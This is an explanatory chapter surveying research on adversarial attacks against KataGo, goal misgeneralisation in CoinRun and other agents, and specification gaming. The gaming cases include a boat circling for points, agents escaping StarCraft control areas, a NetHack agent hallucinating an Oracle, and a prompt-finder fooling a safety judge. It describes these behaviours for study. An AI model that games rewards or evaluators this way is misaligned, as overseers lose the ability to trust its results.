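| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% |

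The December 2023 network had trained on hand-picked ring positions for a year. After Tseng and colleagues reported their attack on it, Wu added examples of the attack to the training, and by May 2024 that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng's team then trained another attacker, which makes KataGo form a larger, longer ring, and it won 56% of its games against the May network at 65,536 visits. The May network may not have been easier to beat than the December one, because the newer attacker was also more effective than the older one against the December network at 65,536 visits.

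The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't capture the stone it needs in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack beat the December network in 91% of games at 512 visits but worked much less well against deeper searches.

The software used to train this attacker ended very long games at a set limit and scored the board as it stood, and the attacker learned to drag out many of its games until they reached that limit. The researchers worried that it could win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. They changed its training objective so that reaching the limit counted as worse than an ordinary defeat, and the attacker stopped stalling.

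For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat all the attackers it had trained against if it searched at least 16 visits per move. The next attacker still won 42% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move. Training that attacker took about a quarter of the computing that had gone into the repaired program. The attacks from different rounds look to a person like small variations on one idea, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each of them.

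This repair did make attacks harder. Another new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repair also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original version won 66% of its games against the repaired one when both used 4,096 visits.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. If this design caused the ring problem, a transformer might avoid it, because it can connect distant points directly. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. But an attacker they adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

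### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, and KataGo's developers had already begun to release larger and stronger ones. Training has continued, and the developers were still asking volunteers for computing time in their May 2026 release notes. The published win rates therefore don't show how a current network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

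Researchers still use KataGo as a standard of good play. Cerioli and colleagues, for example, use it to estimate which player will own each point at the end of professional games played since 1980. They checked these estimates against Leela Zero, which would reveal a quirk of one program but not a weakness that both share. Such a shared weakness probably matters little for their averages, because rings of stones are rare in normal games.

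It could matter more when someone has a reason to look for a weakness. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents game their tasks, uses KataGo as the opponent in its Go problems. The agent starts from a favourable position, gets at most eight moves, and wins only if KataGo resigns. These rules prevent the agent from using the passing trick or building and surrounding a ring from scratch.

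### What self-play leaves out

KataGo's training rewards accurate predictions about games between copies of KataGo. The designers wanted a program that plays Go well against anyone, but these copies are a very narrow sample of possible opponents.

Idealised versions of self-play lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. In a game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player who uses an equilibrium strategy. This guarantee doesn't cover real training, which visits only a tiny share of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

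Self-play is also bad at finding errors that both players share. Suppose one copy of KataGo has built a ring and wrongly evaluates it as safe. The other copy has the same network, so it evaluates the ring as safe too. Surrounding the ring would take dozens of moves and seems wasteful, so the search favors moves elsewhere. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe. An outside opponent that attacks the ring can expose the error.

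Even when a ring does get captured in training, the mistake in judging it has little effect on the average loss. Suppose one position in 100,000 contains a ring that the network misjudges completely, predicting a certain win (+1) when the result is a loss (−1). AlphaZero's squared error for that position is (−1 − 1)² = 4, the largest possible, but averaged over all the positions it adds only 0.00004 to the loss. Reducing the average squared error on ordinary positions by 0.01 would improve the loss 250 times as much as correcting the ring.

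The transformer experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the weakness remained when the network changed and the training method stayed the same. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but they acknowledge that the fault may instead lie in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which they did not try.

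### A lack of skill, not a wrong goal

KataGo's value output predicted a win almost until the capture, so its moves are what one would expect from a program that selects for winning but has badly misjudged the position. The losses were unwanted and unforeseen, but they don't show that it learned to pursue something other than winning. They also don't fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation, which is the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, because KataGo was not competent at handling the rings.

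KataGo's response to extra search also suggests that it was not competently pursuing a goal other than winning. In most of the ten positions that the researchers examined, it switched to a winning move when it could look further ahead. If its goal had been to build large groups, for example, a deeper search should have helped it build them, even at the cost of the game.

The reward was correct too, since KataGo scored nothing for losing a ring and then the game. But the designers trained KataGo without opponents that would attack a ring, so it lacked a skill it needed to win.

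### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

People had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse games for years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. KataGo's wins against strong players and other programs showed that it was strong, but such opponents rarely create rings of stones and don't look for ways to capture them.

An average win rate can hide this kind of failure almost completely. A program that wins 99% of its games against each of 999 opponents and 3% against one more has an average of 98.9% but a worst case of 3%. Elo ratings have the same limitation because they summarise a player's results in a single number, on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

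More training may even make a program more vulnerable to attack. As the transformer program trained, it became stronger in ordinary play but lost more often to the original ring attacker. A very early version of KataGo also held up surprisingly well against later attackers. Wang and colleagues think this was because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. Stronger players normally learn not to make these unnecessary moves.

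### Whether people are any different

KataGo's losses don't show that people are harder to exploit in general. Strong human players also fall into traps, and no human has ever faced an opponent that could play a million games against a frozen copy of them and consult the copy's judgement before every move. Such an opponent might well find a strange way to beat a world champion, but nobody has tested this.

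Tseng and colleagues propose a narrower standard called human robustness. A program meets it if an ordinarily skilled person could not take over at any point in a game and reliably turn a loss into a win. KataGo fails this standard because an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is lost.

People also recover from such a weakness more easily than KataGo does. Someone who understands how one ring was captured can recognise the next, even if it is larger or elsewhere on the board, and can explain the danger to a novice. KataGo's parameters don't change between games, and after more than a year of extra training on rings, it still lost to new versions of the attack. This difference matters more to someone relying on the program than whether humans also have weaknesses. A person who checks KataGo's advice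 may catch its mistake with the ring, but a second copy of KataGo would probably make the same mistake.

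## Agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

KataGo lost its rings of stones because it lacked the skill to save them. Other agents keep their skill in new situations but use it for something their designers didn't want, even though the reward they trained on was correct. The best-known example is an agent that ran past the coin it was trained to collect.

### A coin at the end of the level

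In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels. The agents earned points only for reaching the coin, which gave 10 points and ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

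The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agents sometimes picked up the coin anyway, because it was in their way. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it slightly less often, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

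Like AlphaZero's network, the CoinRun network has a policy output and a value output, which here estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the value output on 950 images from the game. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

The two outputs had learned slightly different things, however, and neither had learned to look for the coin. When the researchers changed the game so that the character could walk through the end wall, the value was highest just in front of the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value output had learned to rate being at the wall highly.

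### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and higher percentages helped more.

To see the effect of moving the coins, suppose there are 100 training levels, each with a coin worth 10 points. One agent always gets the coin, while another always runs right and misses every coin that is not at the end of the level.

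| Levels with a moved coin | Total for "get the coin" | Total for "run right" | Average difference per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 980 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the reward doesn't favor either agent, however long training runs. In the second row, the agent that gets the coin scores higher, but the agent that runs right still earns 98% of the possible points. The real difference would be even smaller, because an agent that runs right hits some of the moved coins by accident.

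Training rarely finds the very best agent, so a small difference in reward may not be enough to rule out one that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour, and ε be how far short of the maximum average reward training may stop. If α ≤ ε, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as good enough. In the second row of the table, α is 0.02, so training that may stop 2% short of the maximum could end with the agent that runs right.

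The share of such levels that training needs varies by environment. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 1% in one of their own three maze environments and about 10% in the other two.

Training doesn't have to put the coin in every position, either. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents then found coins throughout the level.

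### Cheese, gems and keys

In the other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned different kinds of proxy. In one, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

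In a second maze, the agent earned the reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. For the test, the researchers replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the original shape and the original colour. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designers wanted it to seek lines, it learned the wrong goal, but nothing in the training distinguished "go to the line" from "go to the yellow thing".

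The third environment had keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in the test this ratio was reversed. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed the reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it had already collected.

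Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal, either because they are simpler to detect or because they come up more often. An agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so keys give it an earlier target. The agent's behaviour suggests that it had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than only to open chests.

### Two definitions

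These cases fit two published definitions of goal misgeneralisation, which differ in what they require. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

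p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the path's probability if the agent is a "device", which follows a fixed rule for responding to its observations. If the test reward is low and the left side is larger, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They call a system capable of a task if adjusting it to do the task well would be quick compared with training it from scratch. The system's behaviour in the new situation must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. Their definition covers any system that learns, whereas the formal version by Langosco and colleagues applies only to reinforcement learning.

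Suppose the coin in a CoinRun level is on a high ledge that the agent could reach only with a jump it never learned. The agent runs to the end of the level and misses the coin. The first definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently pursued the wrong goal. The second counts it as a capability failure, because the agent couldn't have reached the coin even if it had tried.

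The extra condition helps exclude cases like KataGo's, which a test based only on low reward and goal-directed behaviour could wrongly include. However, "quickly adjust" is vague, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten example conversations about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked the user for the values of the unknowns and then worked out the answer. Every expression in the examples had exactly two unknowns.

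The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It did well with one or three. They had instructed it in the prompt to give the value once all the variables were known. When it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no variables, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. The ten examples were correct and Gopher could add 6 and 2, but it behaved as if its task was to ask at least one question before answering, which also fitted all the examples.

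Another case shows that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incapable one. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that one too. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the points it was losing. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

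Most of these experiments were designed to produce goal misgeneralisation, so they show that it can happen but give little evidence of how common it is. The exception is the sphere agent, which other researchers had built for a different purpose. Shah and colleagues learned of its behaviour from one of them.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

A reward can only affect what an agent learns through the situations in which the agent receives it. If two goals call for the same behaviour in all of those situations, the reward can't favour either. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score:

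score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's real preferences have the weights a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3, so she likes cheap, direct, daytime flights. The assistant happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights. In one of the training examples, Alice chose the first of these three flights:

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
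|---|---|---|
| Direct, at night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the same flight first in both training examples, so the assistant gets a perfect score in training. Suppose Alice then has to choose between a direct day flight that costs 4 and a direct night flight that costs 9. Her own weights give them scores of −4 and −12, but the assistant's weights give them 4 and 11, so it books the night flight, which she likes less.

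Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call training ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Suppose that in some situation outside training, pursuing the second objective gives very poor results by the standard of the first. If the training method might produce any of the agents that do as well as possible in training, it might produce one that pursues the second objective in that situation, because that agent also does as well as possible in training.

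Their main concern is training AI systems to report honestly what they know. If the person grading the answers never makes a mistake during training, then "give the answer you believe" and "give the answer the grader will believe" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers later, on questions the grader gets wrong.

The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. It assumes a training method that does not favour any one of the agents that do equally well, but real methods do favour some. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several training runs with different random starting points, so something other than the reward was consistently favouring "move right" over "get the coin".

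### What predicted the goals that agents learned

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for these other influences. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They first trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents with different training histories.

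The researchers tested each of the 108 agents in 276 new environments. Each environment contained a different pair of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. They ran each agent 100 times with every pair and counted how often it reached each object first.

Brown and Young tested whether agents chose at random between objects they had never had to choose between before. They gave each object a score for each agent, much like an Elo rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

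Some features influenced these preferences much more than others. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and a cross mattered most. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Earlier training also had a lasting effect on what agents valued. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the feature that was new. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Going for red things already earned the reward, so the agent had little need to learn about the shape.

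An agent's full training history predicted its preferences better than its last training goal alone. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and fitted it to these agents and 190 more that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. It correctly predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version given only the last goal. A version given all the goals but not their order reached 87.1%, so on average the goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order.

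In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on one object raises the value of others according to how similar their features are. If φ lists the features of the training object and φ′ those of another object, the other object gains this fraction of the training object's value:

(φ′ · M · φ) / (φ · M · φ)

M is a table of similarities between features, which the researchers estimated from the agents' choices. In it, red has a strength of 4.52, a cross has 8.88, and the link between them is −0.41. For an agent that trains on a red cross, the bottom of the fraction is 4.52 + 8.88 − 2 × 0.41, or about 12.6. The top is about 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.7 for a red diamond. The blue cross therefore gains about 63% of the red cross's value, and the red diamond only 29%. (This leaves out a small adjustment for the agent's initial preferences.)

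Applying these numbers elsewhere would be risky, because Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training history. Their network was convolutional, a type that earlier studies had found to favour shape over colour. The agent in Langosco's maze also had convolutional layers, but it favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line.

### Looking for the levels that separate the goals

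If developers knew which proxy an agent was likely to learn, they could add levels that separate it from the real goal. They usually don't know, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way of finding such levels automatically. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's result.

In the example with two moved coins in 100 levels, the agent that runs right has a regret of 0 in 98 levels and 10 in the other two. Ordinary training averages over all the levels, which gives a regret of only 0.2. The researchers instead use an adversary, a second program that chooses the levels where regret is highest. It would repeatedly pick the two levels with moved coins, where running right earns nothing.

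In theory this solves the problem. An agent that pursues the true goal well in every level has no regret. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret down to ε, the agent is within ε of the best possible result in any mixture of the levels, including mixtures it never trained on.

In practice, the adversary must first find the right levels. One method stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, and another also makes small changes to the stored levels. In mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of these methods worked when 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version changed levels and was also given the best possible result for each one. It did well in all three environments at every share tested above zero, even one level in 100,000.

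Developers normally don't know the best possible result, so they have to estimate it from the best result any agent has achieved so far. In the environment with keys and chests, the agents seldom did well in levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low and the adversary underestimated their regret. The method that changed levels then did worse than ordinary training.

The approach also fails if no available level separates the two goals, unless the adversary can create one, and it relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

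Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the problem in *CoinRun* without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their program, ACE, which belongs to the company Aligned AI, compared images from 50 new levels with the training levels and produced two guesses about what the reward was for. These roughly matched "get the coin" and "go right". A person looked at an example of each and picked the coin. The agent then trained in the new levels on its own estimate of that reward.

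The ACE agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. A version of the ACE agent that pursued both guesses without asking a person got it in 65.4%. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

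ACE did better than the others but still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well it would work in more complex tasks. It also needed access to the new levels before the test, so it would not help with a change that nobody expected.

### Why self-play corrects the same mistake in chess

Material is a proxy for winning in chess, much as the end of the level is a proxy for the coin. Early in training, AlphaZero's network relied mainly on material. But the side with more material sometimes lost in self-play, and training then labeled that side's positions as losses.

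An invented example shows how strong this correction can be. Suppose one side is a rook ahead in 100 positions. It wins in the 80 where its king is safe and loses in the 20 where its king is exposed. A network that looks only at material has to give all 100 positions the same value, and the best it can do is the average, 0.6. Its average squared error is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.6)² = 0.128 + 0.512 = 0.64

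A network that also takes the king into account can predict +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, which reduces the error to zero. Training therefore strongly favors a network that considers more than material. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that learned about the coin would have earned no more reward than one that just headed for the end of the level, because the coin was always there.

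Self-play also exposes some of the mistakes that the adversary searching for high regret would find. If AlphaZero overvalues pieces, its search may find that giving one up leads to checkmate, which the rules score as a win regardless of the network's evaluation. It then plays the sacrifice, and later training includes more such games. This works only if the program can find the move that exposes the mistake. Neither copy of KataGo found the tactic of surrounding a ring of stones, so self-play left that error almost uncorrected.

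### Does "goal" only redescribe the behaviour?

A sceptic could say that "the agent's goal is to move right" only restates that it moves right. The CoinRun network has no memory of earlier moments and does not search ahead, so a habit of pressing right, and jumping when something is in the way, might explain its behaviour just as well.

This objection is hard to dismiss based on CoinRun alone. The test with a wall that agents could walk through ruled out "go to the wall" as a description of the policy's behavior, which shows that researchers can test such descriptions and find them wrong. But walking through the wall is equally consistent with a habit of moving right and with a goal.

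Talking about goals makes more sense for the agent in the cheese maze, because every maze has a different layout and the agent has to make different moves each time to reach the same corner. If it only moved up and right, it would soon hit a dead end. The short description "it goes to the upper right corner" lets us predict where the agent will end up in a new maze, while a list of its individual moves would not.

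The comparison between agents and devices is meant to estimate how likely it is that a goal-directed agent produced a given behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested it on simple paths that they generated themselves. It gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, but only 6.7% for paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

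Brown and Young's results also count against the sceptic. The scores they calculated predicted most choices between pairs of objects that they had not used in the calculation. If "goal" were only a label for what an agent has already done, it would not predict what the agent will do next.

None of this shows that an agent represents its goal internally. Shah and colleagues say their definition doesn't require that, or any "desire" to achieve the goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a stricter concept in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. The CoinRun agent's behaviour in these tests can't show whether it does this, so researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

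Even the weaker, behavioural sense of "goal" matters in practice because it affects how developers should respond to a failure. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating them. Better predictions will help if the system predicts poorly, but they may make things worse if it rates the wrong outcomes highly, because it will get better at reaching those outcomes.

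## Agents that met the stated objective without doing the task

CoinRun's designers rewarded what they wanted, but the agent learned something else. In specification gaming, an agent earns a high score without doing the task, usually because the reward is faulty. DeepMind's article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses two well-known examples, a racing boat and a robot arm.

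### A boat race scored by targets

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing video game. Most players understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well a player raced (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

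The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Circling can earn more points than racing. As an invented example, suppose the course has 40 targets worth 100 points each, and a good player hits all of them in a two-minute race, for 4,000 points. If a lap of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and earns 300 points, the boat completes 16 laps in two minutes and earns 4,800.

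A bonus of 1,000 points for finishing would make racing slightly better than circling here. If the game let the boat circle for ten minutes, the boat could earn 24,000 points, and the bonus would no longer be enough.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that designers add to make a hard task easier to learn. They note that shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". A reward of this kind gives every situation s a number Φ(s), and pays the agent for the change in that number:

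extra reward = γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and let Φ be 1,000 times the fraction of the course the boat has completed. A boat that goes from 30% to 35% of the course earns 50 points, and loses them if it drifts back. A lap of the lagoon ends where it began, so the gains and losses cancel and the boat earns nothing by circling.

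In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. Someone who read only the scoring rule could see that it did not reward finishing, but could not tell that this would matter.

### A block that only had to be high

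In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. By default, the agent earned a reward of 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. That reward is accurate but hard to learn from, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks a brick. Designers therefore look for rewards that an agent can start to earn sooner.

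Krakovna and colleagues describe a task in which the designers wanted an agent to put a red block on top of a blue one. The agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The no-touching condition presumably stopped the agent from holding the block in the air. The agent flipped the red block over where it was, so that its bottom face pointed upwards, instead of lifting it onto the blue one.

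If the two blocks are the same size, the flipped block's bottom face is about as high as that of a stacked one:

| | Stacked block | Flipped block |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom face is one block's height above the table | Yes | Yes |
| Arm is not touching the block | Yes | Yes |
| Top face is above the bottom face | Yes | No |
| Bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block | Yes | No |

The reward covered only the first two rows. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding the other two, and note that a designer can easily miss one. Even the longer list does not specify how hard the arm may hit the table on the way.

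The arm and the learning method could manage the real task, since Popov and colleagues trained agents that stacked the bricks reliably after the equivalent of less than ten hours of practice on 16 robots. The agent therefore flipped the block because the reward was faulty, not because it lacked ability, and the same is true of the boat. Both agents did well by the measure they trained on, but their behaviour was unforeseen and unwanted.

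### The same inventiveness, welcome or unwelcome

Krakovna and colleagues argue that specification gaming and admired discoveries have the same source. A good learning algorithm searches for whatever earns reward, including solutions that people would not think of. The search can produce something like AlphaGo's Move 37 if the specification is right, or the flipped block if it is wrong. They place such solutions on a spectrum, with these two at the ends, and say they have no objective way to tell the kinds apart.

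They also point out that whether the boat's behavior counts as a failure depends on what the researcher is trying to do. The boat raised its score in a way nobody had thought of, which is fine for someone who uses the game only to test whether an algorithm can raise a score, but not for someone who wants a boat that races. They expect accurate specifications to matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

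One test of the claim about the spectrum is to imagine an engineer who has the training records of two agents but doesn't know what either was for. In both, the reward rises, and the agent ends up doing something skilful that no person had tried. To tell which agent made a discovery and which found a loophole, the engineer would also need to know that the first team wanted to win at Go and the second wanted a stack of blocks.

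The collection by Dharna and colleagues includes a behaviour that could count as a discovery or a failure, depending on the goal. Sumeet Batra's team was looking for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid robot to move forward, and classified them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Such simulations normally restart when the robot's torso drops too low. When the team removed that rule, the robot fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground, which the researchers had thought impossible. This was a useful result because the team was collecting unusual gaits, but a team that wanted the robot to walk would have put the rule back.

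DeepMind trained a controller for the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalled in an interview that the controller did this by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again.

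Even people who know what result they want sometimes cannot tell right away whether a program has achieved it. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum optics experiments, and expected it to reach at most nine dimensions of entanglement (a measure of how many ways the particles' states can be linked) with the parts he had allowed. It found a design that reached ten. Krenn wanted such a result, but a fault in the simulator could also have produced it. He and his supervisor discussed it for several days before establishing that the program had rediscovered a real technique from the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about.

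Nobody can sort these solutions from the behaviour alone. The spectrum that Krakovna and colleagues draw runs from less to more correct specifications, and a specification is correct only in relation to what somebody intended. The difference can still be checked once the intention is agreed, since anyone who accepts that the boat was supposed to finish can see whether it did.

Designers' responses to a solution can help show whether the agent did the intended task. DeepMind did not change AlphaZero's rules to prevent sacrifices, but the fusion team took the extra coils away from the controller and trained it again. These responses are less reliable evidence when designers cannot see clearly what the agent did. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover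 between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers had to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Faulty scores and leaky environments

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 accounts drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16 of them, the people involved describe the events in print for the first time. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so most of the accounts describe events that happened while researchers were trying to do something else.

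Some of these failures come from a flawed reward, and others from an environment with too few constraints. Agents trained to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II showed both kinds. One version of the reward function rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back. Agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In other experiments, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. Their reward rose steadily, which made it look as though they were learning to win.

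In the second case the researchers really did want the battles won, so the reward was reasonable. They had assumed, without saying so anywhere, that the agents would do the fighting. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the line between their two categories is fuzzy, since the team could have fixed this with either a penalty or a change to the environment. The repairs in the collection are nevertheless informative, because each shows what a team had left out:

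| Task | What the system did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Win StarCraft II battles | Left the area so that the game's own AI took over | The behaviour of the area's boundary |
| Hide from a team of seekers | Picked up a wall and ran away forever behind it | Added outer walls and a penalty for leaving |
| Explore the world of *Pokémon Red*, with a reward for new screens | Stayed in the first town, where moving flowers and water kept producing new screens | Raised the threshold for what counts as new |
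| Find prompts that make a chatbot answer unsafely | Found prompts that made the automatic judge call safe answers unsafe | Had the judge compare answers instead of scoring them |

Fixing one exploit did not always prevent others. After the hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the playing area, the agents exploited errors in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to "surf" on boxes to get over walls, and hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall so the seekers could not use them.

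One account supports the prediction that better algorithms find more loopholes. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers rewarded agents for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier methods often failed. A new method, which used a language model's judgement of what looks like progress, was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, but its agent stayed on the first level. The agent ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. The environment counted the task as done when a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle. The earlier algorithms had never found this trick.

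Extra skill can also lead an agent away from a loophole if doing the task properly earns more reward in the long run. In *Minecraft*, agents found a glitch that put an item in their inventory without their making it. The reward counted the item, but the agents couldn't use it to build anything else. A version first trained on the opening minutes of many human games didn't exploit the glitch. The researchers think it had learned the basic steps well enough to reach later, more valuable items, which required real tools.

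The collection can't show how common these failures are, because researchers remember and submit their most surprising stories, and nobody counts the training runs in which an ordinary reward produced the expected behaviour. It is useful because it shows how varied the omissions are and that experienced teams make them.

### The actions an agent can take

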